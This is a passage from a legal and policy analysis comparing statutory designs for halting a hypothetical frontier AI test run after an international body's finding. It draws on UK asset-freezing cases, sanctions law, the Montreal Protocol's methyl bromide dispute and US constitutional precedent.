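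The court struck down two terrorism measures made under the Act. One allowed the Treasury to freeze assets on "reasonable suspicion", which went further than the UN resolutions required, and all seven justices rejected it. The other went no further than the UN required, but it automatically froze the assets of anyone on the UN list and gave them no way to challenge the listing in court. Six justices rejected it. Lord Brown dissented because he thought the UN's own decisions made this defect unavoidable.

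The British government was trying to have one of the men in the case, Hani Youssef, removed from the UN list. Because the rule was automatic, the government's own order still kept his assets frozen.

Ministers who used a similarly general power to halt the test run could fail for either reason. They might exceed a power meant only to carry out findings if they acted before one was made, and they would have to give the developer access to a court if they acted automatically on a finding. A clear Act of Parliament would avoid both problems in British law. Parliament acted almost as fast after this case as it later did over the Scunthorpe steelworks. The court quashed the first order on February 4, 2010, after refusing to delay the effect of its judgment. According to HM Treasury's notes to the *Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010* (2010), ministers introduced an emergency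 bill the next day, and it became law on February 10.

### Four sequences for the test run

Suppose the United States has joined a treaty that allows stricter national halts and creates a body to rule on dangerous capabilities. The body might rule on day 75, or on day 130, ten days after the run's planned end.

| Sequence | If the body rules on day 75 | If the body rules on day 130 |
|---|---|---|
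| National halt on day 60, before any finding | Run is stopped halfway; a finding of danger supports the order | Run is still halfway if officials have renewed the order; idle chips have cost $420 million |
| Provisional halt on day 60, ending on day 90 unless the body confirms it | A finding of danger extends the halt | Halt has lapsed; the developer has completed 100 of 120 days' training |
| No halt until a finding triggers one automatically | Run stops with 75 days' training complete | Training ended on day 120 |
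| National halt on day 60, kept after a finding of no danger | Halt continues if US law allows | Halt continues if US law allows; idle chips have cost $420 million |

A national halt before any international finding would require Congress to let an American official act on American evidence. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be enough, and the statute wouldn't have to mention the treaty. The developer could sue over the official's authority or reasons. The halt would still work if the international finding were slow, because the run cannot finish while the chips are idle. But the developer would bear the cost of the delay, so the bill's requirement of a new finding for each renewal is important.

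A provisional halt needs a statute that sets a low threshold for the first 30 days and requires an international finding after that. British sanctions law has a similar arrangement. Under *2019 No. 577* (2019), the Treasury can list someone urgently because the United States, the EU, Australia or Canada has already imposed similar sanctions. The listing eventually lapses unless the Treasury certifies that the full legal test is met.

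The developer could challenge the provisional halt immediately, but 30 days leaves little time for more than emergency relief. A judge might still hear the case after the order expired, since courts make an exception for measures that are likely to recur but end too soon to be reviewed in time.

Under this design, a government could end the halt by stalling the body. The Montreal Protocol's parties deadlocked over methyl bromide in November 2003 and needed a special meeting four months later. That delay was about as long as the entire test run. If the halt lapsed on day 90, training would finish on day 150, and a finding after that could affect only what the developer did with the model. Congress could reduce this risk by letting an official extend the halt once, with a judge's approval, while the body was still deliberating.

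An automatic halt would require a statute that made it illegal to continue a run after a finding against it. The developer would sue the American official responsible for enforcement, because the international body would probably be immune. The developer would argue that Congress had handed power over an American company to foreign officials, whom no American had appointed and who had given the company no hearing. The government would reply that Congress had made the rule itself and that the finding only triggered it. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Field v. Clark* (1892), about a tariff that depended on how other countries taxed American goods, but in that case the president decided whether the condition was met.

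Under this design the developer would benefit from delay, so it might be slow to hand over its logs. A finding on day 130 would come too late to stop anything unless the statute also covered release, further training and internal use. Congress could have the halt begin when the body opened an inquiry, but then a developer could lose weeks over an unfounded complaint.

The last sequence needs a statute under which national power does not depend on the international body's conclusions. Congress could easily remove that independence by accident. Its methyl bromide law required the EPA to follow a schedule "in accordance with, but not more stringent than" the treaty's, although the Montreal Protocol lets countries be stricter. Similar wording in a halt statute would end the order on day 75.

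If the statute allowed the halt to continue, the developer would ask a court to find that officials had ignored the best evidence. Officials would need to explain why they disagreed with the international body, perhaps by pointing to classified tests it had not seen. Another country that objected would have to use the treaty's dispute procedure, because American courts generally presume that treaties create no rights for others to enforce. In this sequence, a late finding hurts only the developer, which could wait 70 days for a favorable finding that did not end the halt.

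### Automatic effect or a fresh decision

A finding that takes effect automatically avoids the delay of waiting for officials to decide. After the March 2004 decision on methyl bromide, the EPA took nine months to issue its rule. If American officials took that long after a finding on day 75, they would act more than seven months after the test run had ended. The British emergency Act shows that a government can move much faster when it wants to, but governments also refuse to carry out international decisions, as Texas did in Medellín's case and Congress did over Rhodesian chrome.

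A private group would have trouble forcing a reluctant government to act. The environmental group in the methyl bromide case had standing to sue because the rule created a measurable risk, which the EPA estimated as a 1 in 129,000 lifetime chance of nonfatal skin cancer. Nobody has comparable statistics for an unfinished model. The group still lost, because the international decision was not enforceable law. Congress could make refusal harder by writing that the secretary of commerce "shall" halt a run after a finding, instead of "may". A judge could then order the secretary to act if someone had standing to sue.

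The Youssef and Kadi cases show that the accountability objection to automatic effect is serious. The objection is weaker if the United States has a veto in the body, because an American representative would have had to allow any finding against the test run. But that representative might be a diplomat trading votes on several issues, and the developer would have had no chance to answer the evidence.

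The better design is probably a short automatic halt followed by a national decision. Britain used a similar design for UN sanctions from 2017, while it was still in the EU. For up to 30 days, while the EU had yet to act, Britain could treat a person on a UN list as if the EU had listed them too. Under this design, a finding on day 75 of the test run would stop the chips that day. The commerce secretary would have until day 105 to adopt the finding and publish reasons, which the developer could challenge in court. If the secretary did nothing, training would resume and finish on day 150, and the idle time would have cost $180 million.

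Congress could reverse the default, so that the halt continued unless the secretary publicly rejected the finding. That would make it harder for an administration to let a dangerous run restart through inaction. But it would also leave a foreign body's decision in force without an American official's approval, the arrangement a US court would be most likely to strike down.
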